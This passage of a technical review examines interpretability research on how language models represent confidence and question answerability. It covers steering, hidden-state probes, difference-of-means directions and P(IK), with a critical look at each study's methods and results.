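Subtracting the vector instead pushes the model towards low confidence. On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The steered rates are averages over layers 30 to 40 of the model's 62. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence push, as one would expect if steering towards high confidence made it answer questions it would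 otherwise have skipped.

Steering could work by changing Gemma's confidence or how Gemma responds to a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstention option and the real options, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. Controlling for question difficulty raised the first share to 71.0%.

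This analysis is weaker evidence than the percentages make it seem. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever option 5 was more probable than each of the other four. A shift of probability from the real options to option 5 is therefore almost the same as abstaining, and was almost certain to account for much of the effect. The steering vector has a related problem, because the margin used to build it includes the probability of abstaining. The experiment shows that a direction in the hidden states controls how often Gemma abstains, but that direction may combine confidence in the answer with a tendency to choose option 5.

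### Giving the model a threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers changed the rule for when to answer instead of changing the hidden states. They told each model to estimate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely its answer was to be correct, and to answer only if the estimate was above a threshold $T$, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they would skip. For GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had almost equal effects on the common scale (1.03 and 1.09).

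A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold rose above its confidence. At 80% confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 76%, close to the ideal. That point was 67% for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 46% for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o abstained half the time even when its confidence was well above the threshold. Even DeepSeek switched gradually, and on its fitted curve it would still abstain about a third of the time at 80% confidence and a 50% threshold.

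Kumaran and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the model first forms a level of confidence and then compares it with a threshold. The fourth phase supports this reading, because a measurement made before the model saw any threshold remained predictive at every threshold. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions might also have changed the model's confidence. Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. The model hardly responded to the original version, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

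### The role of stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in words. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probabilities did, as in the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues. Its AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones was 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated answer confidence. Yet adding stated confidence to a regression that already included answer confidence better predicted abstention in all four models. Adding answer confidence to stated confidence also improved the predictions. The two measures therefore carry partly different information about whether a model will abstain.

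Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined what the extra information was. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across eight models and four question sets. In the four models without reasoning, token probabilities also predicted the choice better than correctness, but the average difference in AUROC was only 0.015.

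Such a difference could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below a cut-off, the rating would predict abstention perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder predicted the choice to answer or abstain with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness with only 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Stated confidence thus seems to include a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether it is right.

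Hidden states in Gemma 4 31B fit this account. A linear probe on the states right after the model's answer, before the prompt about abstaining, predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same position reached only 0.66. Kumaran then took a steering direction for stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities. Steering along what remained towards low confidence still made the model abstain more.

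### How far does the result extend?

In the original experiment, Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The four models in the table therefore all abstain fairly readily when a prompt suggests it, and the finding that confidence predicts abstention in "every" model applies only to them. Llama may compare its confidence with a very low threshold, or its confidence may play no part in whether it abstains.

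The second-phase prompt encouraged caution, with advice such as "better to be safe than sorry", so the fitted balance points describe the models' behavior under that prompt rather than fixed traits. The prompt also made abstentions ambiguous, because a model that chose option 5 might have been unsure which option was correct or might have accepted the false hint that none was. When Kumaran removed the cautionary sentence in the later study, models abstained less, but their stated confidence still predicted their choices better than it predicted correctness.

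All four phases used multiple-choice questions. Kumaran's later study also used free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, but only with reasoning models. Stated confidence again predicted whether these models committed to an answer. The probability of the final answer was a poor measure of their confidence because their uncertainty is spread over a long text. The results for token probabilities therefore come mainly from multiple-choice questions.

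A test with penalties for wrong answers gives a less favourable picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points and abstaining scored 0. With confidence $c$, the expected score for answering is $c - \lambda(1-c)$. This is at least 0 when

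$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A model should therefore require 50% confidence to answer when the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, about 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100. The ten models barely changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, even when prompted to use their confidence to decide. With penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, between 12% and 62% of a model's decisions matched those implied by its stated confidence.

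Applying the formula externally to each model's stated confidence improved every model's score on these questions, but all ten scores were still below zero, so a model that always abstained would have done better. Besides responding little to the penalty, the models stated far too much confidence. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had an average stated confidence of 0.89 and an expected calibration error of about 0.50.

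The results may differ from the fourth phase of the earlier experiment partly because the instructions differed. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold in percent, while Wang and colleagues left them to work one out from the penalty for wrong answers. The models also differed, and no one has yet tested both kinds of instructions on the same models. A model that can follow an explicit threshold may therefore not become more cautious when wrong answers carry a larger penalty.

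All 1,000 SimpleQA questions had a correct option, so the four-phase experiment only tests what a model does when it may not know an answer that exists. It can't show whether an unanswerable question lowers the same confidence, or why models so often answer impossible questions. Testing this would require hidden states from questions that have no answer, and steering along a direction for unanswerability rather than for confidence.

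## Do hidden states show that a question cannot be answered?

Most of the evidence comes from reading tests, in which a model receives a passage and a question that the passage may not answer. When the answer is missing, models often make one up. Even then, their hidden states can differ from those for answerable questions, and researchers can measure that difference without relying on the reply.

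### Early evidence from three models

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters: Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML. They used SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs) and MuSiQue (whose questions require facts from several paragraphs). To make questions in the last two datasets unanswerable, they replaced a paragraph that contained the answer with a closely related one.

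They looked only at whether a model tried to answer, whatever the answer was, and scored it by F1. This combines precision $P$, the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions, with recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely abstained. Adding a hint that told them what to reply if the passage had no answer raised F1 by up to 80 points. The table shows Flan-UL2's results in percent. The last row is calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

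| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's replies, prompt with hint | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe on hidden states, ordinary prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The hint also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by about 8% on average. The last row is there because a method can get a high F1 just by calling every question unanswerable, especially on Natural Questions, where 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. The probe's F1 of 87.3 on that dataset is therefore a modest result, and its 90.4 on SQuAD is much stronger.

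The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply. Slobodkin and colleagues trained it on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. Its F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4 across the three models and three datasets. Adding the hint changed these scores by about one point or less, except for OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where F1 rose from 75.5 to 84.9. The hint greatly changed the models' replies, so its small effect on most of the probe's scores suggests that the hidden states contained much of the information about answerability without it.

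A search through less probable replies supports this. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial replies while the model writes, and normally returns only the best one at the end. Slobodkin and colleagues instead counted the model as abstaining if any of the surviving replies acknowledged that the answer was missing. With three surviving replies, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4. Across all their tests, exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 8 points. So for many unanswerable questions, an abstention was among the model's top few replies but ranked below an invented answer.

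To find out whether the models use the information, the researchers erased it. Their method changes the hidden states as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from predicting answerability from them. If only one number in the hidden state varied with answerability, for example, the method would give that number the same value for every question. They applied the erasure to Flan-UL2's last layer on SQuAD, as the model produced the first token of its reply. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 with the wider search. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some unrelated damage.

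The result covers one model and one dataset. The erased component also comes from the last layer, which feeds directly into the next-token probabilities, so it may partly encode a higher probability for words that begin an abstention. Erasing it would then reduce abstention without changing whatever made those words more likely.

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) calls the probing result foundational, and later studies have extended it. Some look at earlier layers, where the signal is further from the choice of words, and others use no examples of unanswerable questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) covers questions that leave out necessary information, questions about a passage that leaves it out, and questions that nobody can answer. It also adds a mechanism that makes the model ask a clarifying question whenever the detector flags a turn in a conversation.

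### A direction from two averages

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained probe with a simple subtraction. They ran a model on $M$ unanswerable and $N$ answerable questions, each with its passage, and averaged the hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages is the direction:

$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h^{(j)}_{\ell,p} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h^{(i)}_{\ell,p}.$$

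The first sum runs over unanswerable questions and the second over answerable ones. Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $p$. The researchers used the positions between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, where the model has processed the whole passage and question but has not written anything.

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. If the average is (1, 1) for answerable questions and (1, 3) for unanswerable ones, the direction is

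$$(1,3) - (1,1) = (0,2).$$

Scaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1). The score of a new hidden state is its dot product with this unit vector, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. A state of (4, 2.5) scores 4 × 0 + 2.5 × 1 = 2.5. The two averages score 1 and 3, so the midpoint is 2 and the new state falls on the unanswerable side. The state's first number doesn't affect the score, because the two averages don't differ in that number.

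In a real model, each layer and position gives its own direction. Lavi and colleagues chose among them by steering. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage had no answer, so they added each candidate direction to the hidden state and measured the probability $p_i$ that the reply to validation question $i$ would begin with "un", the first token of that word. They kept the direction with the highest average log-odds over the $K$ validation questions:

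$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The best candidates came from near the middle of both models tested, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layers 26 and 27 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers used the validation questions to set the threshold, rather than placing it at the midpoint, and chose the value that came closest to flagging every unanswerable question and no answerable ones.

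### From one set of passages to another

Lavi and colleagues used the three datasets from the earlier study and added RepLiQA, whose questions concern documents that people wrote for the test, so a model can't have learned their contents in training. For each dataset, they used 1,200 questions to compute the direction, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing, half of them unanswerable. On validation questions from the same dataset, the direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.99.

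The direction's score often identified unanswerable questions better than the model's own replies did. On RepLiQA, the score flagged 96.1% of them, while Llama abstained on only 41.9%, even when the prompt told it to check whether the passage contained the answer.

Applying a direction from one dataset to another is a harder test. The table shows the results for Llama when the direction comes from SQuAD. Each score is the average of the F1 for answerable questions and the F1 for unanswerable questions, so calling every question unanswerable would score only about 33.

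| Test set | Probe trained on SQuAD | Direction from SQuAD | Same direction, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| RepLiQA | 73.4 | 91.7 | 91.5 |
| Natural Questions | 75.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 |
| MuSiQue | 53.8 | 48.6 | 77.0 |

The probe did slightly better on the dataset it was trained on, but the direction did much better on RepLiQA. A probe can use any pattern that helps on its training data, including how widely the hidden states spread around their averages. The direction is a difference of averages, so it is less able to fit such patterns, which may be why it generalizes better.

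On MuSiQue, the SQuAD direction with its original threshold identified 97.9% of the unanswerable questions but only 16.4% of the answerable ones. The direction still separated the two groups, but all the scores had shifted. In the two-number example, the averages on a new dataset might be (1, 2) and (1, 4). The direction would be the same, but the old threshold of 2 would classify an answerable question with a score of 2.5 as unanswerable. With a new threshold for each dataset, the transferred directions performed on average within 2.6% of those computed from the test dataset itself.

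Setting a new threshold requires labeled questions from the new dataset, though, so this transfer is only partly automatic. The researchers adjusted the threshold for the direction but not for the probe, which may explain some of the direction's advantage in the last column. Without the adjustment, the direction was significantly more accurate than the probe in 7 of the 12 transfers between datasets, in each model. The direction carried over less well to questions without a passage, especially those with false premises.

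Some apparent errors were mistakes in the test sets. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by hand and found wrong labels in 26. One question, about where in the body the ileum is, was labelled "unanswerable" although the passage describes the ileum as the final part of the small intestine. Eighteen of the 26 came from Natural Questions, where an automatic procedure had chosen the paragraphs that supposedly lacked the answer. In another 12 of the 100 questions, the passage contained an answer but did not clearly link it to the question, and 53 were genuine failures of the direction.

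These numbers can't be used to correct the accuracy figures, because the researchers examined only the direction's errors. They didn't count any wrong labels among its apparent successes, which would have inflated its accuracy.

### Steering towards abstention and away from it

Lavi and colleagues scaled the chosen direction to length 1 and steered both models with it at strengths $\alpha$ from −2 to 2, changing only the hidden state at the chosen layer and position. At $\alpha = 2$, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, averaged over the datasets. They also abstained on 95.2% of answerable ones. Strong steering thus produced abstention almost regardless of the question, and it would be useless as a way to make a model abstain more accurately. At $\alpha = -2$, abstention fell to 19.4% on unanswerable questions and 2.0% on answerable ones. (This scale can't be quite right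 for Gemma, whose scores along the direction run into the tens of thousands, so that adding 2 would hardly matter. The researchers presumably scaled the direction differently there.)

They describe the negative steering as ablating the direction, but they actually subtracted it. Ablation removes a component from the hidden state, as in the erasure experiment on Flan-UL2, whereas subtraction pushes the state towards the answerable side and possibly far past it. The subtraction also changed only one token's hidden state at one layer, so later layers could still get information about the passage from the other tokens. That may be why the models still abstained on about a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

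The high abstention rates are less surprising because the researchers picked the candidate direction that most raised the probability of "un", then measured abstention on validation questions again. This selection did not guarantee that the direction would also sort new questions by answerability, so the two results together are stronger evidence than the abstention rates alone. The direction may still mix a representation of missing information with a tendency to say "unanswerable", much as the confidence direction in the four-phase experiment mixed confidence with a tendency to choose the abstention option.

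### Different kinds of unanswerability

Missing context, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises are all reasons to abstain. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each reason in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The directions partly overlapped, with cosine similarities between pairs ranging from 0.24 to 0.57, where 1 means that two directions point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

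The researchers then looked for the one direction that captures as much as possible of all three. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a set of vectors into perpendicular components in order of importance. The leading component accounted for 55% to 67% of the total, depending on the model, compared with 33% if the three directions were perpendicular.

Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of the answerable questions they had previously answered. Adding a random direction of the same size did so on at most 13%. The shared direction also produced abstention rates of 88% to 93% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions not used to compute it.

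The steered models' answers show why this effect needs careful interpretation. In one example, the TriviaQA question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but after steering, Llama replied that there was no record of any such person and Gemma called it a trick question. Neither reason had any basis in the question. Qwen often rejected a question and then answered it anyway. Lim and colleagues also found that steering increased abstention in open-ended conversation, where answerability does not apply. They leave open whether the direction represents abstention specifically or a general tendency to withhold.

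Surface cues could also distort a direction when the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by building pairs of questions that differ in one place. The question of when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out has a clear answer, but without "2006" it could refer to more than one film. Another pair replaces a real novel with an invented one. With 64 pairs of each type, the resulting directions steered Qwen3 4B more strongly than directions from unmatched datasets.

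That comparison favours the matched pairs, because Itai and colleagues built the test questions the same way. At the layers where steering worked best, the directions for ambiguous questions and for invented things had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. This fits the partial overlap Lim and colleagues found, though the two studies used different questions and models.

Questions about obscure facts have answers, but the model may not know them. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steered three models along a difference-of-means direction for "unknown" on 4,000 such questions from the PopQA dataset. On questions that the models had answered wrongly with low confidence, abstention rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, respectively. On questions they had answered wrongly with high confidence, it rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points.

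The same experiment shows that a direction can work better for reading a model's internal state than for changing its behavior. When the researchers transferred a probe from one model to another, it kept 89% to 96% of its advantage over guessing. A transferred steering direction increased abstention by only 30% to 79% as much as the receiving model's own direction did. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* describes an earlier experiment in which steering along a direction for mathematical solvability did not change the final answers.

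### Does the passage make the question more predictable?

*Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that needs neither a trained probe nor labeled questions. The measure compares how well a model predicts the words of the question with and without the passage. A passage with too little information should improve the predictions less.

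Kim and colleagues applied the model's output step, which normally follows only the last layer, to the hidden states at every layer. This gives a probability $p_\ell$ for each token $q_t$ of the question. The entropy at layer $\ell$, for a question of $T$ tokens and a context $C$, is

$$H_\ell(Q \mid C) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\ell(q_t \mid q_{<t}, C),$$

where $q_{<t}$ stands for the question's earlier tokens. The layer-wise usable information is the drop in entropy due to the context, summed over all layers:

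$$\mathrm{LI} = \sum_\ell \big[H_\ell(Q \mid \varnothing) - H_\ell(Q \mid C)\big].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the input is the question alone. If a layer gives each token of the question a probability of 1/4 without the passage and 1/2 with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and that layer contributes 1 bit. If the passage makes the question harder to predict, the contribution is negative.

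The method requires one pass through the model with the passage and a short one without it, which together take 1.01 to 1.16 times the compute of a single pass. Kim and colleagues report that semantic entropy, in the version they ran, takes about 100 times the compute of a single pass.

On SQuAD, the measure classified 74.8% of questions correctly, compared with 51.8% for a probe on the last layer. On Natural Questions the two were almost level, at 55.9% and 55.2%. The large gap on SQuAD is probably due more to a poor probe than to the measure. Slobodkin and colleagues got an F1 of 82.8 to 90.4 from last-layer probes on the same dataset, and a probe by Lavi and colleagues scored 83.6 in Llama. Kim and colleagues also report 26.1% for a probe on the first layer. The probe had only two options, so reversing all of its decisions would have given 73.9%, nearly the measure's score, which suggests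 that something went wrong with the baseline.

Results from different prompts are harder still to explain. Kim and colleagues compared average scores on 100 examples from QuAC, a dataset of conversations about a passage:

| Text added to the prompt | Answerable | Unanswerable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this question answerable?" | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.001 |
| "Did your family like cappuccino?" | 0.180 | 0.155 | 0.025 |
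| "Do you like your answer?" | 0.161 | −0.023 | 0.184 |

The direct prompt about answerability produced almost no gap, less than an irrelevant prompt about cappuccino. Kim and colleagues take the consistently lower scores for unanswerable questions as evidence that the measure is robust. A difference of 0.001 between averages can't support that, and even the larger gaps are hard to judge without knowing how much scores vary from question to question. The direct prompt slightly improved accuracy on SQuAD, to 76.4%, so its effect may depend on the dataset.

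Another problem is that the measure uses the probability of the question's own words, which a passage can make easy to predict without containing the answer. For example, a paragraph about a treaty makes a question about the treaty's name more likely, whether or not the paragraph gives the name. In QuAC conversations without any added instruction, the scores were between about −4 and −5, so the passage's effect, summed over the layers, was to make the question harder to predict. This is hard to reconcile with reading the score as the amount of information the passage supplies.

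### How far is a question from answerable ones?

Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tried another way to do without examples of unanswerable questions. The method averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt, then subtracts the average for all prompts in the experiment, which removes what they have in common. For the resulting vector $x$, the score is the cosine distance from the average $c$ of the answerable prompts:

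$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}.$$

The method treats a larger distance as a sign that the question is unanswerable. It still needs a set of prompts known to be answerable, which is half of the usual labels.

Du tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on matched pairs of prompts: 50 in mathematics, 30 about Python code and 10 about facts. One pair consists of requests for the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime, which doesn't exist. The AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84 for mathematics and 0.77 to 0.82 for code, but for code the difference in average distance was statistically significant only in Qwen.

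The factual pairs gave no reliable signal. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels to see what chance alone would produce, found no significant result in any model, even though the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.71. The scoring method may explain why the AUROC was above chance level. Du measured each prompt's distance from the average of the answerable prompts, and each answerable prompt pulled that average towards itself. This bias can be considerable with only ten answerable prompts. It is smaller with the 50 used for mathematics, where the result easily passed the same test.

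The two-number example shows a more general weakness of measuring distance from answerable questions alone. If we don't subtract the overall average, a typical unanswerable state of (1, 3) has a cosine distance of about 0.11 from the answerable average of (1, 1). A state of (4, 1) is farther away, at about 0.14, even though its second number, the only one that differs between the two groups, matches the answerable average. The method uses no unanswerable questions for comparison, so it can't separate deviations that indicate unanswerability from those that don't.

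Du's results suggest that this happens in practice. Of the 50 impossible mathematics prompts, 19 were closer to the average factual prompt than to the average mathematical one in all three models. Many of these 19 concerned infinite or nonexistent objects, such as the last Fibonacci number. The distance may therefore partly measure how unusual a question is for its type. In a separate analysis of 20 of the pairs, the gap was largest in layers 2 to 5, far earlier than the middle layers that Lavi and colleagues selected. Du acknowledges that unusual wording could contribute to this gap. Some labels are also debatable. For example, a question about 17 times the current number of Jupiter's moons is labelled unanswerable, although a model with the latest count could work it out.

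## Is low confidence the same signal as recognising an unanswerable question?

Developers often have a model abstain when its confidence score falls below a single threshold. This can catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions only if confidence drops in both cases. To test this, Wagner distinguished correct answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and answers to unanswerable questions. For each question, Wagner measured the model's confidence in its answer and its hidden state just before it answered.

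### Two measurements on the same questions

The five models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. Each was asked 150 answerable and 150 unanswerable questions from SelfAware (120 of each for Qwen 3B) and told to answer in a few words. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly.

Wagner measured confidence using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token's probabilities, and took the hidden state from the last token of the prompt. To keep the comparison fair, Wagner trained one logistic regression on the confidence measures and another on the hidden state for each task. The table shows each classifier's AUROC on new questions.

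| Data and task | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: correct vs. wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Confidence: answerable vs. unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state: correct vs. wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state: answerable vs. unanswerable | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Confidence was a poor guide to answerability, and even its small advantage over guessing may come from correctness. Imagine a score that picks out every correct answer but can't tell wrong answers from unanswerable questions. If the model answers a share $a$ of the answerable questions correctly, the score's AUROC for answerability is

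$$a \times 1 + (1-a) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+a}{2}.$$

This formula predicts 0.64 for Gemma, which got 28% correct, and 0.71 for Llama, which got 42% correct. All five models scored below their predicted values, so these results give no reason to think that confidence responds to answerability itself.

The hidden states were better than confidence at identifying answerable questions in every model, and in the three largest models they also predicted correctness well. Hidden states can therefore contain information about both answerability and correctness, so confidence should be contrasted with the particular direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, rather than with hidden states as a whole.

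### The L-shaped pattern

The results are easiest to picture on a chart with confidence on the horizontal axis and the answerability score from the hidden-state classifier on the vertical axis. Wagner put both on a common scale, where 1 is one standard deviation. Gemma's averages were:

| Outcome | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | −0.23 | 0.86 |
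| Answer to an unanswerable question | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Correct answers are at the top right of the chart, wrong answers are at the top left at almost the same height, and unanswerable questions are almost directly below the wrong answers. A confidence threshold is a vertical line on this chart, so it can separate correct answers from the other two groups, but it can't also separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions.

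The results were similar in the other models. The difference in confidence between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was 3% to 35% as large as the difference between correct and wrong answers. It was largest in Qwen 3B, which was *more* confident on unanswerable questions than on those it got wrong.

The classifier's training could have produced part of this pattern, because correct and wrong answers shared the label "answerable" and the classifier was not trained to separate them. Wagner therefore trained a new classifier on only correct answers and unanswerable questions, then applied it to wrong answers. If it had learned to detect correctness, the wrong answers should have scored like the unanswerable questions. Instead, their average score was 71% to 85% of the way from the unanswerable average to the correct-answer average, and the score separated them from unanswerable questions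 with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

That figure fell steadily with model size, from 85% in Gemma to 71% in Qwen 14B, so the new classifier picked up some information about correctness, and more in the larger models. The check rules out the labels as the main cause of the pattern, but it doesn't rule out the source of the questions. All the answerable questions came from the same trivia and reading datasets, so a classifier that recognized their style would also group correct and wrong answers together.

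### How much of the signal is in the wording?

Wagner trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a question but not their order. Without a language model's hidden states, it separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.87. Much of the 0.97 to 0.99 AUROC obtained from hidden states could therefore reflect vocabulary. Yin and colleagues had tried to limit such differences by choosing the answerable questions closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. But in a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, about 90 were on subjects rare in trivia, such as philosophy.

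A later check suggests that wording doesn't explain everything. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a similar word-based classifier reached 0.94 on SelfAware. The researchers then took six models of up to 31 billion parameters and removed from their hidden states whatever the words could predict. Probes on what remained still scored 0.81 to 0.92. But word counts don't capture every feature of style, so some surface cues may have survived.

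Wagner also wrote questions about invented countries and matched them with ordinary questions about real ones. In Gemma, the only model in this test, a probe trained on SelfAware separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. SelfAware and the country questions share little vocabulary, so the probes must have used something other than shared words.

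On the country questions, Gemma's answer confidence was also a good guide (AUROC 0.90), because the model was less sure of its answers about countries that don't exist. Other models may not show this drop in confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device language model on 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that does not exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them. On ordinary factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of its accuracy.

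### Asking the model whether it knows

Researchers can ask a model about its own knowledge instead of measuring its confidence in an answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two ways to do this. For P(True), researchers have the model propose an answer, then show it the question and answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question, without reference to any particular answer.

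Kadavath and colleagues got P(IK) from an extra output added to the model rather than from a prompt. They trained this output to predict what share of 30 sampled answers would be correct. In a 52-billion-parameter model, it separated the trivia questions the model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. When trained only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.606 on a test of completing story passages.

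P(IK) also changed with the text supplied in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. A low P(IK) alone therefore does not show whether a fact is missing from the model or from the prompt.

The score could also just measure how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly, each model's average P(IK) was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the questions it got right. The score therefore contained a little information about the particular model.

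Wagner used a simpler version of P(IK), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether it can correctly answer the question. On SelfAware, this score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 in the Qwen models. The AUROC for P(True) ranged from 0.62 to 0.78.

If Gemma had perfectly predicted which questions it would answer correctly, its AUROC would be only 0.64 by the formula above, because it would output "no" for the answerable questions it was going to get wrong as well as for the unanswerable ones. Its actual AUROC was 0.88, which means that its "yes" depended more on whether a question was answerable than on whether Gemma could answer it correctly. Its average P(IK) for answerable questions was 0.77, although it answered only 28% of them correctly.

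The models' outputs therefore contain information about answerability, even if the probability of the answer does not. Another way to extract this information is to compare a model's tendency to answer with its tendency to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) calculated the difference between the two at the end of the prompt for 30 combinations of models and datasets. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811.

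### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a harder test because its questions with sound premises and those with false premises come from the same Reddit forum. Many of the false premises are also easy to miss. One question, about how insects survive the winter when they have such a short lifespan, wrongly assumes that all insects are short-lived. Wagner gave each model 500 questions of each kind. The table shows the range of AUROC values over the five models, with the SelfAware results for comparison.

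| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | not tested | 0.43–0.67 |
| Bag of words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average hidden states | not tested | 0.74–0.78 |

Most of the near-perfect separation seen on SelfAware disappeared. The hidden states still performed best, well above the bag of words, but an AUROC of 0.78 means that they ranked more than a fifth of pairs in the wrong order. Confidence performed close to chance. Asking the models directly about the premise helped little, because they judged most premises to be sound. Qwen 7B's average soundness score was 0.93 on questions with a sound premise and 0.84 on questions with a false one.

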